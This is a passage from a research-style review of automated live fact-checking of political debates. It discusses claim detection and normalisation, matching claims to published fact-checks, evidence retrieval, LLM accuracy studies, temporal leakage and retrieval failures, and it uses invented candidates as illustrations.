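Human labels are 1 for check-worthy sentences and 0 for others. Gemma 3 4B gave "President Obama said you keep your doctor, you keep your plan" a score of 0.10, so it would have dropped the sentence. Its scores on the three most similar labelled sentences were 0.70 too low on average, so the method added 0.70, giving a corrected score of 0.80. With ten similar sentences, the method raised the startup model's F1 on the debates from 0.51 to 0.63. It can also make a score less accurate. "I have no loans from Russia" is check-worthy, but the method lowered its score from 0.30 to −0.33 because the model's scores on similar sentences were too high on average.

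### Rewriting a sentence so that it stands alone

Claim normalisation can change which claim the system checks. LiveFC normalises claims with Mistral-7b, a small LLM, using a prompt to make the text formal and self-contained, remove redundant words, and resolve pronouns, dates and other references.

Suppose Governor Hale, who took office in January 2023, says in a debate in October 2026, "Governor Pike left us a mess. She'd cut the rural clinic fund by a third the year before." A correct rewrite would be "Governor Ann Pike cut the state's rural clinic fund by a third in 2022." But the second sentence alone doesn't show who "she" is or which year Hale means, so a model that receives only that sentence might produce "Governor Dana Hale cut the state's rural clinic fund by a third in 2025."

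The system then finds the 2025 budget, which shows that the fund grew, and displays "Disputed" next to Hale's name. The search and verdict are correct for the rewritten claim, but Hale never made that claim. An editor would have trouble spotting the error from its wording alone, because the claim is clear, specific and about the right topic.

V and Setty's component tests cover claim detection and verdicts but not this step. *UNH at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) describes using an LLM to critique and improve normalised claims from social media posts. The LLM was told that claims should be consistent with the original post, but the scores requested were only for verifiability, likelihood of being false, public interest, potential harm and check-worthiness. The false claim about Hale's budget cut would score well on all five. A score for faithfulness to the speaker's words would be more useful for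 live fact-checking, and showing those words beside the rewritten claim would let viewers catch some of the errors.

### ClaimGate's cheap filter

Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues (2026), in *CLAIMGATE*, describe a system that avoids rewriting the transcript before detection, because an LLM could change the claim. The system is a research prototype that checks spoken claims about traffic law and allergies on a single desktop computer. It works in four steps:

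1. A speech recogniser collects words until the speaker pauses for 3.5 seconds or reaches 35 words.
2. A "claim gate" made of two small classifiers decides whether the passage contains a checkable claim. The passage continues if either classifier flags it.
3. The system searches its collection of official rules, and stops if even the closest match isn't similar enough.
4. An LLM restates the claim, picks one of the five retrieved rules or none, quotes the relevant words and decides whether the two match. Ordinary code turns that decision into "supported", "contradicted" or "not covered".

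The gate takes about 3 milliseconds and the LLM about 1.8 seconds, so discarding chatter early saves nearly all the computing time it would otherwise take. It also prevents verdicts on sentences that make no claim. The median delay after the end of a passage was 1.86 seconds.

The first version of the gate had only traffic-stop chatter as examples of what to discard, and it passed 77 percent of the passages in a recording of an unrelated laboratory meeting. After the researchers added everyday conversation to the training data and included the similarity check in step 3, 8.7 percent got through. The improved gate passed 112 of 117 test claims (96 percent) and none of 30 everyday sentences. With only 30 everyday sentences tested, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 11 percent.

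The full system gave the right answer on 80 percent of 141 traffic-law claims. It called a true claim false or a false claim true five times, compared with 20 times for the same LLM with no rules to consult. On 148 allergy claims, it was right 88 percent of the time and again made five of these serious errors. The researchers wrote all the test claims, and real speech would be messier.

The gate, trained on traffic stops, caught only 57 percent of the allergy claims, so the researchers dropped it for that subject and relied on the similarity check. The similarity check passed 146 of the 148 claims, but also 10 of 25 lines of ordinary clinic talk. This is a bad sign for political debates, which jump between subjects and have no fixed rulebook to compare a sentence with. A filter that needs little computing could still work for debates, but its developers would need to test it on topics missing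 from its training data.

### Opinions, promises and insinuations

Detectors tend to miss vague claims. In *RAVE*, Li and Zubiaga (2025) had GPT-4o pick out verifiable claims from political speech. Everything it flagged was verifiable, but it found only half of the verifiable sentences, or 53 percent when given web search results. One sentence it missed was about the state's roads and bridges: "we found a way to make significant progress all across the state". A fact-checker could check that against inspection records, but the sentence has no date, number or name to make it look like a factual claim.

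Promises can cause the opposite error. Li and Zubiaga's system passed a social media post listing what the writer would do as president, including nationwide mask mandates and free testing, because the list was specific enough to resemble facts. If Reyes says, "I'll reopen every rural hospital," and the detector passes it, the system might find that the hospitals are closed and mark his promise as disputed.

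Predictions are hard to classify because they often contain a claim about the present. A fact-checker can't verify "If she wins, our last six rural hospitals will close" before it happens, but can check whether six are left. Opinions can also contain factual claims. ClaimBuster's labellers learned to treat a sentence beginning "I think everybody understands" as check-worthy because it went on to call the situation "the worst financial crisis since the Great Depression". A detector that associates "I think" with opinions might discard that sentence.

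Insinuations are probably the hardest sentences to handle. Suppose Reyes asks, "How many of her donors made money when those hospitals shut?" Viewers will hear an accusation, but the labelling rules for both ClaimBuster and the Israeli data treat many questions as non-factual, so a detector trained on them would probably drop this one. If the detector did select it, the system would have to rewrite it as a checkable claim, "Hale's donors profited from hospital closures", which Reyes could truthfully deny having said.

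### How selection changes each candidate's record

LiveFC displays a running count of each speaker's claims and verdicts. Viewers are likely to read this count as a measure of honesty, but it depends on which sentences the detector selected.

Suppose Hale and Reyes each make ten false claims. Eight of Hale's contain numbers, because she is defending her record, but only two of Reyes's do. The detector finds 90 percent of claims with numbers and 50 percent of the others. On average, it will find about eight of Hale's false claims and six of Reyes's. Even if every verdict is correct, the system will report about 40 percent more false claims from Hale than from Reyes, though they made the same number.

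Selecting the wrong sentences also distorts the tally of false claims. Gemma 3 4B flagged "I was in the Senate before I became secretary of state", which is true and undisputed. Including such remarks can make a candidate look more honest. If Hale makes 40 claims worth checking and 10 are false, her share of false claims is 25 percent. Adding 20 true remarks about her career lowers it to 17 percent.

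Human fact-checkers also concentrate on the claims they consider worth checking rather than a random sample, as *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) points out. The creators of ClaimBuster's dataset hoped that automatic selection would reduce human bias, and that using many trained labellers would make an ideological slant less likely. Using many labellers helps when their biases differ, but not when most of them share a preference. A shared preference for statistics, for example, can favour one candidate without anyone intending it.

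Checking almost everything leaves less room for editorial choice. LiveFC came close to this, giving 691 verdicts on a debate in which PolitiFact checked 30 claims. But V and Setty acknowledge that LiveFC selected some claims that were not significant enough and that they removed these afterwards, which is also an editorial choice.

Developers could measure the problem by having people from different parties label every sentence of several debates, then publishing the detector's recall and false-alarm rate for each candidate, separately for true and false claims. Until a system passes such a test, it would be safer to show verdicts on individual claims without adding them up by candidate.

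## Matching live speech to fact-checks already published

Politicians repeat themselves, so the quickest way to check a claim is often to find a fact-check that a journalist has already published. Better algorithms can reduce the number of unsuitable matches, but they can't help when nobody has fact-checked the claim.

### How the software finds a match

A matching system needs a database of fact-checks that software can read. Most of the data comes from ClaimReview, a tagging system that Adair's team at Duke developed with Google and others. A fact-checker adds a short piece of code to an article to record the claim, who made it and the verdict. In 2020 the database held roughly 60,000 claims, about a third of them relevant to American politics, according to the journalism institute Poynter.

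Suppose one entry reads "Nine rural hospitals have closed since Governor Dana Hale took office", and Reyes now says, "Nine country hospitals have gone under on Governor Hale's watch." The simplest way to connect the two is a word search, which finds fact-checks that share words with the new sentence and gives rare words more weight. "Hospitals" and "Hale" would probably be enough here. But a word search alone can't match "gone under" to "closed", so Squash's developers added a large list of synonyms.

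Sentence embeddings deal with paraphrase better. They work like the voice embeddings used in diarisation, but represent meaning instead of sound. The system compares the new sentence's embedding *a* with each stored embedding *b*:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and lower as they diverge.

Word search and embeddings are fast enough to scan a whole database, but they are fairly crude. Many systems therefore use a slower model, often an LLM, to compare the new claim with each of the best candidates and re-rank them. In *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), which matches social media posts to scientific papers, re-ranking with an LLM accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement over word search alone.

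A ranking always has a top result, even when nothing in the database is relevant. The system therefore needs a minimum similarity score, like ClaimGate's, below which it shows nothing.

### Squash's wrong matches and long silences

Squash's matching relied on Elasticsearch, a tool for building search engines. In a live test on President Trump's State of the Union address in February 2020, Squash displayed 14 relevant fact-checks and 20 irrelevant ones, a precision of 41 percent (Adair, 2020, *Squash report card*). A relevant fact-check isn't necessarily about the same claim, so the share of pop-ups with the right verdict for what Trump had just said may have been lower.

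At the 2019 address, Squash had displayed only six relevant fact-checks. Adair considers the increase a significant improvement, but he doesn't say how many irrelevant ones Squash displayed that year, so the increase could have come from showing more fact-checks of every kind.

Squash made some bizarre mistakes, such as when it matched a line about men walking on the moon to a Washington Post fact-check about how long it takes to get a permit to build a road, in the 2019 test. Both contained the word "years". Adair's colleagues, technologist Christopher Guess and project manager Erica Ryan, thought Squash often put too much weight on a single word or number. Guess began tagging fact-checks by subject, so that Squash would compare a claim about guns with fact-checks about guns. Adair calls the approach promising, but the team never tried it at scale.

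The team later added an editing tool called Gardener. Squash suggested three fact-checks for a claim, and an editor used Gardener to choose one to display or reject them all. Besides rejecting bad matches, an editor can pick the right fact-check when it is second on the list, where an automatic system would display the wrong one. But the editor has to read three summaries while the debate continues.

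Guess didn't think better software would remove the need for an editor. He told Poynter (2021) that 90 percent accuracy is excellent for machine learning, but one wrong match in ten could inflame arguments about political misinformation.

Gardener could not fix the other problem, which Adair found the most frustrating. Squash often displayed nothing while politicians made one factual claim after another. During a Biden news conference in 2021, it found two matches in more than an hour. Adair attributes this to a shortage of published fact-checks. Squash may also have missed fact-checks that were in the database, and to find out, people would have to search it by hand for each unmatched claim. But Squash did best at national debates and conventions, where several outlets had already checked the candidates many times, and this supports Adair's explanation.

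Ryan and Guess estimated that Squash needed dozens of fact-checks on a single candidate. The fact-checks also had to cover a wide range of topics, since a hundred articles on capital gains tax would not help when the candidate talked about schools. Few state or local politicians are fact-checked that often, so the team could not use Squash at their events.

### When a near match gives the wrong verdict

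Viewers can easily spot a mismatch between road permits and moon walks. A fact-check of a slightly different claim is more dangerous because they have little reason to doubt that it applies.

Suppose that in June 2025 a newspaper checked the claim "Nine rural hospitals have closed since Governor Hale took office" and rated it false. State records showed that six had closed and three others had stopped admitting inpatients. By October 2026, three more hospitals have closed. The table shows four things Reyes might say then.

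| Reyes's sentence | What has changed | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Nine rural hospitals have closed since Hale took office." | The date | True |
| "By June 2025, nine had closed or stopped admitting inpatients." | The qualifier | True, on the article's own figures |
| "Nine rural hospitals closed in the four years before Hale took office." | The years | Unknown from the article |
| "Nine rural hospitals have closed in the state next door since Hale took office." | The place | Unknown from the article |

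All four sentences are close to the checked claim in wording and topic, so a matching system could easily display "False" for each of them. In the first row, Reyes repeats the claim word for word, so comparing the two sentences could not reveal the problem. The system would have to account for the article being sixteen months old and the number of closures changing over time.

Full Fact's *Towards a common definition of claim matching* (2021) proposes a strict test that would exclude all these matches. A new claim matches a checked one only if they have the same truth conditions, meaning that no possible state of the world makes one true and the other false. "Boris Johnson stated that inflation fell to 2%" and the same sentence about Emmanuel Macron fail this test.

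Sometimes a verdict carries over in one direction only. A fact-check that rates "inflation is exactly 2.9%" true also supports "inflation is about 3%". But if it rates the exact figure false, "about 3%" could still be true, since the real figure might be 3.1%.

Researchers often use a broader definition, under which two claims match if the same evidence can settle both. In *Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs*, Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga (2025) discuss two claims about the sitcom *Friends*: that it would stay on Netflix throughout 2019, and that it would leave after the end of 2018. The claims contradict each other, but they match because one article could address both.

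That definition works well for a journalist looking for the relevant article. It is unsafe for a system that displays the article's verdict on screen, because a "False" rating for one of those claims would appear beside the other. Good results on the broader task therefore don't show that software can safely display old verdicts by itself.

Developers can reduce near matches by comparing the details separately. Full Fact first used embeddings alone, but they often confused different people or places, according to its *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025). The charity added software that identifies the names in each sentence, then trained a model to predict whether two claims match. It has since added a generative AI model, which needs fewer examples to learn from and is easier to adapt to new languages. *FactReview* (2026) applies a stricter test to claims about scientific papers, rejecting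 a match if one claim leaves out a condition that could change whether it is true. In an audit of 600 candidate pairs, precision was 96.4 percent and recall 94.1 percent. Political speech is worded more loosely, but the same rule would handle "closed or stopped admitting inpatients" correctly.

### How well current software matches claims

Software has become good at finding the right fact-check when one exists. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams matched social media posts against more than 200,000 fact-checked claims. Each system's score measured how often a relevant fact-check appeared in its top ten results.

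| Posts and fact-checks | Word search | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Both in English | 75.0% | 91.6% |
| Same language, average of ten languages | 81.2% | 96.0% |
| Languages may differ | 60.3% | 85.9% |

Ranking the right fact-check in the top ten helps an editor who has time to read the list, but a pop-up has room for only one. The test also doesn't measure whether a system correctly shows nothing when no fact-check matches, as is the case for most sentences in a debate. Every post in the test had a match because the organisers found the posts through links in fact-checking articles.

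Debate speech is also harder to match than a written post. In *The Role of Context in Detecting Previously Fact-Checked Claims*, Shaar, Alam and colleagues (2021) studied 695 pairs of sentences from political events and matching PolitiFact claims. Only 42 percent of the pairs had a sentence that made sense alone and a fact-check that addressed it directly. In 28 percent, the sentence depended on others around it. For example, Trump's remark in a 2016 debate that "those stories have been largely debunked" makes sense only after the moderator's question about women who had accused him of groping them.

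The researchers scored their system by mean average precision. When each sentence has one correct match, this is 1 if the match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. An earlier system scored 0.602 in a test where the training and test data included sentences from the same debates. It scored 0.429 on debates later than any in its training data. Resolving pronouns and adding information from the three sentences before and one after raised this to 0.532. A live system could do the same if it waited for one more sentence. Even the test on later debates involved some leakage, because PolitiFact checked some of the claims from scratch after the event.

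LLMs can help decide whether a fact-check returned by the search truly matches a claim. In Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga's test, a small Mistral model reached an F1 of 96.9 percent on 500 matching pairs and 500 non-matching ones. In practice, far fewer than half of the pairs match, which lowers precision, as in claim detection. Suppose a debate contains 200 check-worthy claims, the search returns ten fact-checks for each, and 15 of the 2,000 pairs are true matches. A model that is right about 97 percent of both kinds of pair would accept about 15 true matches and 60 false ones, a precision of 20 percent. The Mistral model would probably accept fewer false matches, because its errors in the test were more often missed matches than false ones. Matches are rarer still in everyday media monitoring. Full Fact's software makes ten million sentence comparisons a day and finds only dozens of genuine matches,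 according to the newsletter News Machines.

*Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic test. The researchers gave seven LLMs 16,000 pairs that an embedding search had already picked out as similar, of which people judged only 16 percent relevant. The best macro-F1 was about 0.83. In about 65 percent of the 420 errors the researchers reviewed, the model had accepted a fact-check only because it was on the same topic. This was especially common when both statements came from the same person. That is a bad sign for debates, where a system will mostly compare candidates' claims with fact-checks of the same candidates. The models date from before the second half of 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

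Re-ranking can't recover a fact-check that the initial search missed. In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) edited claims the way social media users do and measured how much worse the search became. Typos lowered word search's score by 15 points, which suggests that transcription errors could do similar damage. Adding a "not" lowered one embedding model's score by 27 points, while a larger model built from an LLM lost about one point. But if a search still finds the article after someone adds "not", the article checks the opposite claim, so it is useful but its verdict has to be reversed.

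### Are there enough fact-checks to match?

Full Fact's *Multitasking, AI tools and 22,785 words of preparation* (2025) says that brand-new claims from politicians are "rarer than many people perhaps realise", though Squash's silence during Biden's news conference might suggest otherwise. The charity relies on politicians repeating themselves when it covers debates live. Its AI tools flag possible repeats, and its staff check those first. It published more than 20 posts during the first televised debate between Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer in 2024.

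Shaar and colleagues' results also point to a lot of repetition. Their system scored 0.590 when they assigned whole debates to training or testing at random, but 0.429 when they tested it on later debates. They suggest that politicians repeat themselves most in events that are close together, so a random split often puts similar speeches in both sets.

But a matching system can match a repeated claim only if someone has already checked it. Full Fact follows a few national party leaders closely and, during the 2024 campaign, kept adding to a long document of claims it expected to hear again. A candidate for governor, though, may repeat a claim at thirty rallies without any fact-checker looking into it.

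The number of fact-checking organisations has started to fall. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counts 437 active projects worldwide on June 1, 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped publishing. The United States total fell from 65 to 61 that year. One of the losses was the Washington Post's Fact Checker column, formerly one of Squash's three main sources at national events. Output seems to have fallen too. *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025) reports about 6 percent fewer fact-check articles in 2025.

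There are still more than twice as many fact-checking projects as in 2016, but their finances are weak. Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in early 2025. In an International Fact-Checking Network survey of more than 100 organisations, three-quarters described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis. Google had helped pay for Full Fact's AI tools and gave the charity more than £1 million in 2024, but it ended its support in 2025 (Full Fact, 2025). Full Fact owns the software and is still developing it, Press Gazette reported.

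ClaimReview lost its most visible use in June 2025, when Google stopped showing the checked claim and the fact-checker's conclusion in its search results. Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) says that fact-checkers got no warning. Google told the International Fact-Checking Network that the change affected very few results and had no impact on traffic to fact-checkers' pages, according to Poynter (2025). The tags still work, because ClaimReview is an open standard that any developer can use, and Adair has urged fact-checkers to keep adding them. But fact-checkers now have less reason to do so, since tagging no longer makes their work stand out in Google's results.

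By July 2025 fact-checkers had tagged more than 250,000 articles, about four times the 2020 total. Even if outlets keep closing, this archive will grow, but many of its verdicts will go out of date and many of the politicians it covers will leave office. Local newsrooms could fill some of the gaps in the archive. Several in the United States have joined Gigafact, a project whose members publish short "fact briefs" that answer a factual question with yes or no. A system like Squash would probably have shown very little during most of the 25 state debates that Verum Signal covered in 2026.

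## Finding evidence for a new claim while the event is still running

When no fact-checker has examined a claim, a live system has only about a minute to find evidence itself.

### From a claim to a few passages

Evidence retrieval usually starts by splitting the claim, as LiveFC does. Reyes's claim about fourteen rural hospitals raises at least two questions: which hospitals have closed, and when each one closed. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) includes a typical prompt for this step. The sub-claims should not overlap and should keep the meaning of the original. Leaving out a question can change the verdict. For example, if the system never looks up what counts as a closure, it will use whichever total it finds first.

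The searches then return pages that overlap heavily. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, remove pages with the same web address and then texts that are nearly identical. They measure the overlap between texts A and B with Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two news stories each contain 200 different words and share 180 of them, the score is 180/220, or 0.82. This is above the 0.8 cutoff, so one story is removed. If a reporter rewrites one story so that they share only 100 words, the score is 0.33 and both are kept, even if both took their figure from the same press release.

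Finally, the system ranks what is left, because an LLM needs time to read every page. Lu and Setiawan use sentence embeddings, as in claim matching, and keep the five passages closest in meaning to the claim. The closest passage isn't always the most useful. A live blog that quotes Reyes could easily rank above the state's licensing list, a table of names and dates that doesn't contain the word "fourteen".

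### ClaimCheck and the cost in time

Putta, Devasier and Li (2025), in *ClaimCheck*, describe a system that checks claims against the live web with Qwen3-4B, an LLM small enough to run on a home computer. It works in five steps:

1. The LLM plans a set of web searches.
2. The system runs them on Google. The public demo reads only the top three results, to save time.
3. The LLM summarises each page in at most five sentences and discards irrelevant pages.
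4. The LLM combines the summaries and decides whether anything is missing. If so, the system searches again.
5. The LLM chooses a verdict: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence.

ClaimCheck got 76.4 percent of verdicts right on 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims that fact-checking organisations had already checked. Earlier systems with much larger LLMs reached at most 75.2 percent. But a program that always answered "refuted" would score 61 percent. Some of the labels are debatable. "Joe Biden wants to ban fracking" is labelled refuted, while "Joe Biden said he wants to ban fracking in the US" is labelled conflicting evidence. Putta and colleagues think such cases limit any system to about 80 percent.

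Checking a claim took 66 seconds on average on a data-centre processor and 79 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Putta and colleagues don't give times for the separate steps, but the same system took 32 seconds with o4-mini, a model that runs on OpenAI's servers. Searching and downloading therefore probably take about half a minute at most, and the small LLM's reading and writing take up the rest. Turning off the LLM's step-by-step reasoning saved only 5 seconds and lowered accuracy on 100 claims from 75 to 54 percent.

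If a 90-minute debate contained 100 check-worthy claims, one copy of ClaimCheck would need 110 minutes to check them, so the last verdict would arrive at least 20 minutes after the debate ended. At that rate, the 691 claims that LiveFC judged in one debate would take more than 12 hours. Developers can run many copies at once to avoid a queue, but each claim would still take about a minute. Commercial search tools are much faster. GPT-4o with OpenAI's built-in search took about a second.

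### When the answer is already on the web

The largest of these tests on political claims gave LLMs a great deal of help. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or "Not enough information". Some models could search the web, and some were reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

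The researchers also ran every model with "curated context", a set of summaries from a database they had built. The table gives macro-F1 for some of the models when given six summaries.

| Model | Claim only | Web search | Summaries | Search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
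| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | – | 0.89 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |

Reasoning added little when the models had only the claim. Search helped the OpenAI models a lot but not Gemini, which almost never cited a page. The summaries helped every model and raised GPT-4o's score with search from 0.76 to 0.92.

That last gain is very weak evidence that LLMs can check new claims. The database consisted of GPT-3.5's summaries of PolitiFact articles, and each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. For 98 percent of the claims, the six summaries included one of the article about that exact claim. The model mostly had to work out which summary matched and copy the verdict. The study is good evidence that LLMs can do this kind of claim matching when the fact-check already exists.

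Even the score of 0.76 depends partly on PolitiFact's answers. Before it received any summaries, GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46 percent of its responses. It may have read the article more often, since 36 percent of its responses had no links. Newer tools also use existing fact-checks. *Althea* (2026) reports a small comparison in which ChatGPT, running GPT-5, got ten out of ten claims right. For one claim, about a house the Obamas had rented, one of the tools in the comparison displayed the rating from the fact-checking site Snopes.

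DeVerna and colleagues conclude that LLMs are limited more by access to the right information than by reasoning. This seems right for claims that PolitiFact has already checked. For a new claim, the right information would be raw records such as budgets and licensing lists, and the researchers didn't test whether the models could reach a verdict from those. They acknowledge that they didn't test breaking news either. They also found that models often gave a rating when the summaries didn't include the matching article, and a new claim normally has no such article.

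### Newer models and same-day news

Models from 2026 do better, but they still make many mistakes on PolitiFact's claims. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) includes a test in which GPT-5.4 scored how misleading 2,159 claims were. With only two categories, its macro-F1 was 0.725. It caught 91 percent of the false or mostly false claims but wrongly flagged about a third of the true or mostly true ones. At those rates, in a debate with 80 true claims and 20 false ones, GPT-5.4 would flag about 18 of the false claims and 27 of the true ones.

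*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the best guide for evidence that is only hours old. Over two weeks in February 2026, the researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 percent correctly and Grok 4 95.0 percent. These high scores depended on search, since accuracy fell to between 51 and 61 percent without it.

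Live fact-checking is harder than this test, which gave systems five possible answers to choose from. When the researchers removed the options in a one-day test, average accuracy fell from 87 to about 71 percent. The questions were also based on true stories, whereas a debate claim may be false. When Suzgun and colleagues added a false detail to the questions, models that had scored 88 to 96 percent dropped to between 19 and 70 percent. The worst model accepted the false detail 64 percent of the time. Every original question also had a published article that answered it, and a new debate claim might not.

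### What the system could have known at the time

Researchers who test a system on old claims have to hide everything published after each claim. Search engines' date filters do this badly. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked Google's filter on 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes. For 71 percent of the questions, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41 percent, at least one page revealed the answer. This happens because publishers update old pages and sidebars show newer stories. Putta and colleagues restricted ClaimCheck to documents published before each claim, but the system searches through Google, so later information may have raised its score somewhat.

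Filtering pages by their content works much better. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that only 1.37 percent of 10,000 search results still contained later facts after this filtering.

Lu and Setiawan measured how much automated fact-checking benefits from evidence published after the claim. They searched web addresses, page data and archived copies for the publication dates of the evidence that comes with AVeriTeC's claims. The point-in-time version kept only the evidence they could date to the day of the claim or earlier. They gave Qwen3-14B up to five passages for each of 2,513 claims and asked it whether the claim was supported or refuted.

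| Claims | Number | Accuracy, point-in-time evidence | Accuracy, all evidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence dated before the claim | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 |
| Some evidence dated before the claim | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 |

Later evidence raised accuracy by 6.3 points overall and macro-F1 by 7.9 points, but hindsight doesn't explain all of these gains. For the claims in the first row, the model had no evidence in the point-in-time test, so the 9.0-point gain came from having some evidence instead of none. Much of the missing evidence may have existed when the speaker made the claim, because the researchers left out anything they couldn't date to before the claim, and about 60 percent of all the evidence had no publication date they could recover.

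In the second row, the model had evidence in both versions, so the 3.1-point gap is closer to the effect of hindsight alone. But the point-in-time version lost some pages only because they had no date, so Lu and Setiawan treat 3.1 points as the most that hindsight could account for. On a second dataset, QuanTemp++, the gap was close to zero, because only about 4 percent of the evidence was newer than the claims.

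The distinction matters less for a live system, which lacks evidence whether a page doesn't exist or the search can't find it. A claim that is minutes old will often resemble those in the first row. The model got 74.6 percent of those claims right with no evidence, but answering "refuted" every time would have scored nearly as well, because about two-thirds of AVeriTeC's supported and refuted claims are refuted.

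Information from training also helped Qwen3-14B. Many of the claims date from 2020, and its training data probably included how the events turned out. To test this, Lu and Setiawan gave the model claims without evidence. When they replaced the names, places and dates with placeholders, the share of true claims it correctly identified fell from 42 to 13 percent. It labelled the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020 as certainly true with the details visible and certainly false with them hidden. GPT-2-XL, an older model whose training data predates nearly all the claims, did not show this drop.

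A model can't recall a figure that came out this morning. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna without search answered only 24 of 103 open questions about facts that had changed after its training. Benchmark scores of 75 to 85 percent therefore probably overstate performance on brand-new claims, though we can't tell from these studies by how much.

### Changing the subject

A debate can move from hospitals to tariffs to policing in ten minutes, so a system also has to handle subjects its developers didn't test. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) ran the same systems on four datasets. Two of the systems, AIC CTU and Sanctuary, had come first and second in a 2025 competition based on AVeriTeC. For comparison, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each dataset, using the claims without any evidence. The table gives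 macro-F1 scores.

| System | AVeriTeC (general web claims) | SciFact (biomedicine) | Climate-FEVER (climate claims) | ClimateCheck (climate posts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctuary | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| AIC CTU | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Simple classifier, no evidence | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

Sanctuary scored 0.70 on biomedical claims but only 0.31 on social media posts about climate. The classifier that read no evidence scored almost twice as high on the climate posts. It had an advantage because it had learned from other posts in the same dataset which kinds of claim tended to be true, but a system that finds useful evidence should still do better than one that looks for none.

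ClimateCheck was hard partly because the posts and the evidence use different language. A post like "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast" shares few words with a scientific abstract. Claim normalisation should help with this in debates, but it may not turn "shut" into a state agency's wording, such as "converted to outpatient status".

Usmanova and colleagues then replaced the retrieved evidence with evidence that people had selected, which raised the accuracy of two Llama models by 14 to 22 percentage points. They also tested Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, on 63 AVeriTeC claims. It got 81 percent right from the claim alone, 38 percent with passages from a basic word search, and 87 percent with the human-selected evidence. Letting it search again when its answer was uncertain raised its accuracy with searched passages from 38 percent to only 48 percent.

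So poor evidence can be worse than none. The drop is probably unusually large, since a commercial search engine would find better pages than a basic word search, and the 81 percent must come partly from memory. But a live system has no memory of a new claim to rely on when its evidence is poor.

Researchers disagree about whether finding the evidence or interpreting it is the bigger problem. Usmanova and colleagues blame retrieval, as do Suzgun and colleagues, who traced 71.5 percent of the chatbots' errors to finding nothing relevant or using the wrong source. But *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models often had the right page among their results and still gave a wrong answer. Its 144 questions were about facts that change quickly, so the web contained several versions of each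 answer. The best model, GPT-5.4 with search, got 70.1 percent right.

The studies' choice of questions explains much of their disagreement. A system will often find too little evidence when checking a state debate, and so much when checking a presidential debate that it has to choose what to use. The studies also classify errors differently. Suzgun and colleagues count a chatbot's answer from a similar but wrong article as a retrieval problem, but Hu and colleagues count it as a reasoning problem if the right article was also in the results.

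### Five ways a search can mislead

The examples in this table are invented.

| Failure | What the candidate says | What the search finds |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | Reyes mentions a hospital closure announced an hour ago | Nothing about it |
| Outdated statistics | Hale gives the unemployment rate published that morning | Last month's rate |
| A similar but different claim | Reyes gives the number of rural hospitals that have closed | A report on all hospitals |
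| Sources that repeat the speaker | Reyes says fourteen hospitals have closed | His press release and five stories quoting it |
| Planted or manipulated pages | Hale says the rural clinic fund has grown | A fake news report with a false budget figure |

The system should abstain when there is no evidence yet. ClaimCheck takes a riskier approach by instructing the LLM to mark a claim refuted if no credible source supports it. This makes sense for old rumours, which would usually have left some trace if they were true. The rule also helps on AVeriTeC, since only 7 percent of the claims in ClaimCheck's test are labelled "not enough evidence". In a debate, though, it could mark Reyes's true statement about the new closure as false. *LLMpedia* (2026) uses a safer rule, under which a claim counts as refuted only if the evidence contradicts it. Waiting for evidence doesn't always help. *CAAFC* (2026)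 describes 63 claims about particular people or companies that nobody could check without internal records.

Hu and colleagues measured how much some of the other failures matter by giving GPT-5.4-mini the right evidence for each question, surrounded by misleading pages.

| Added to the right evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages and pages about similar questions | 55.6% |
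| All of these and planted pages, with web addresses visible | 43.1% |
| The same pages, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

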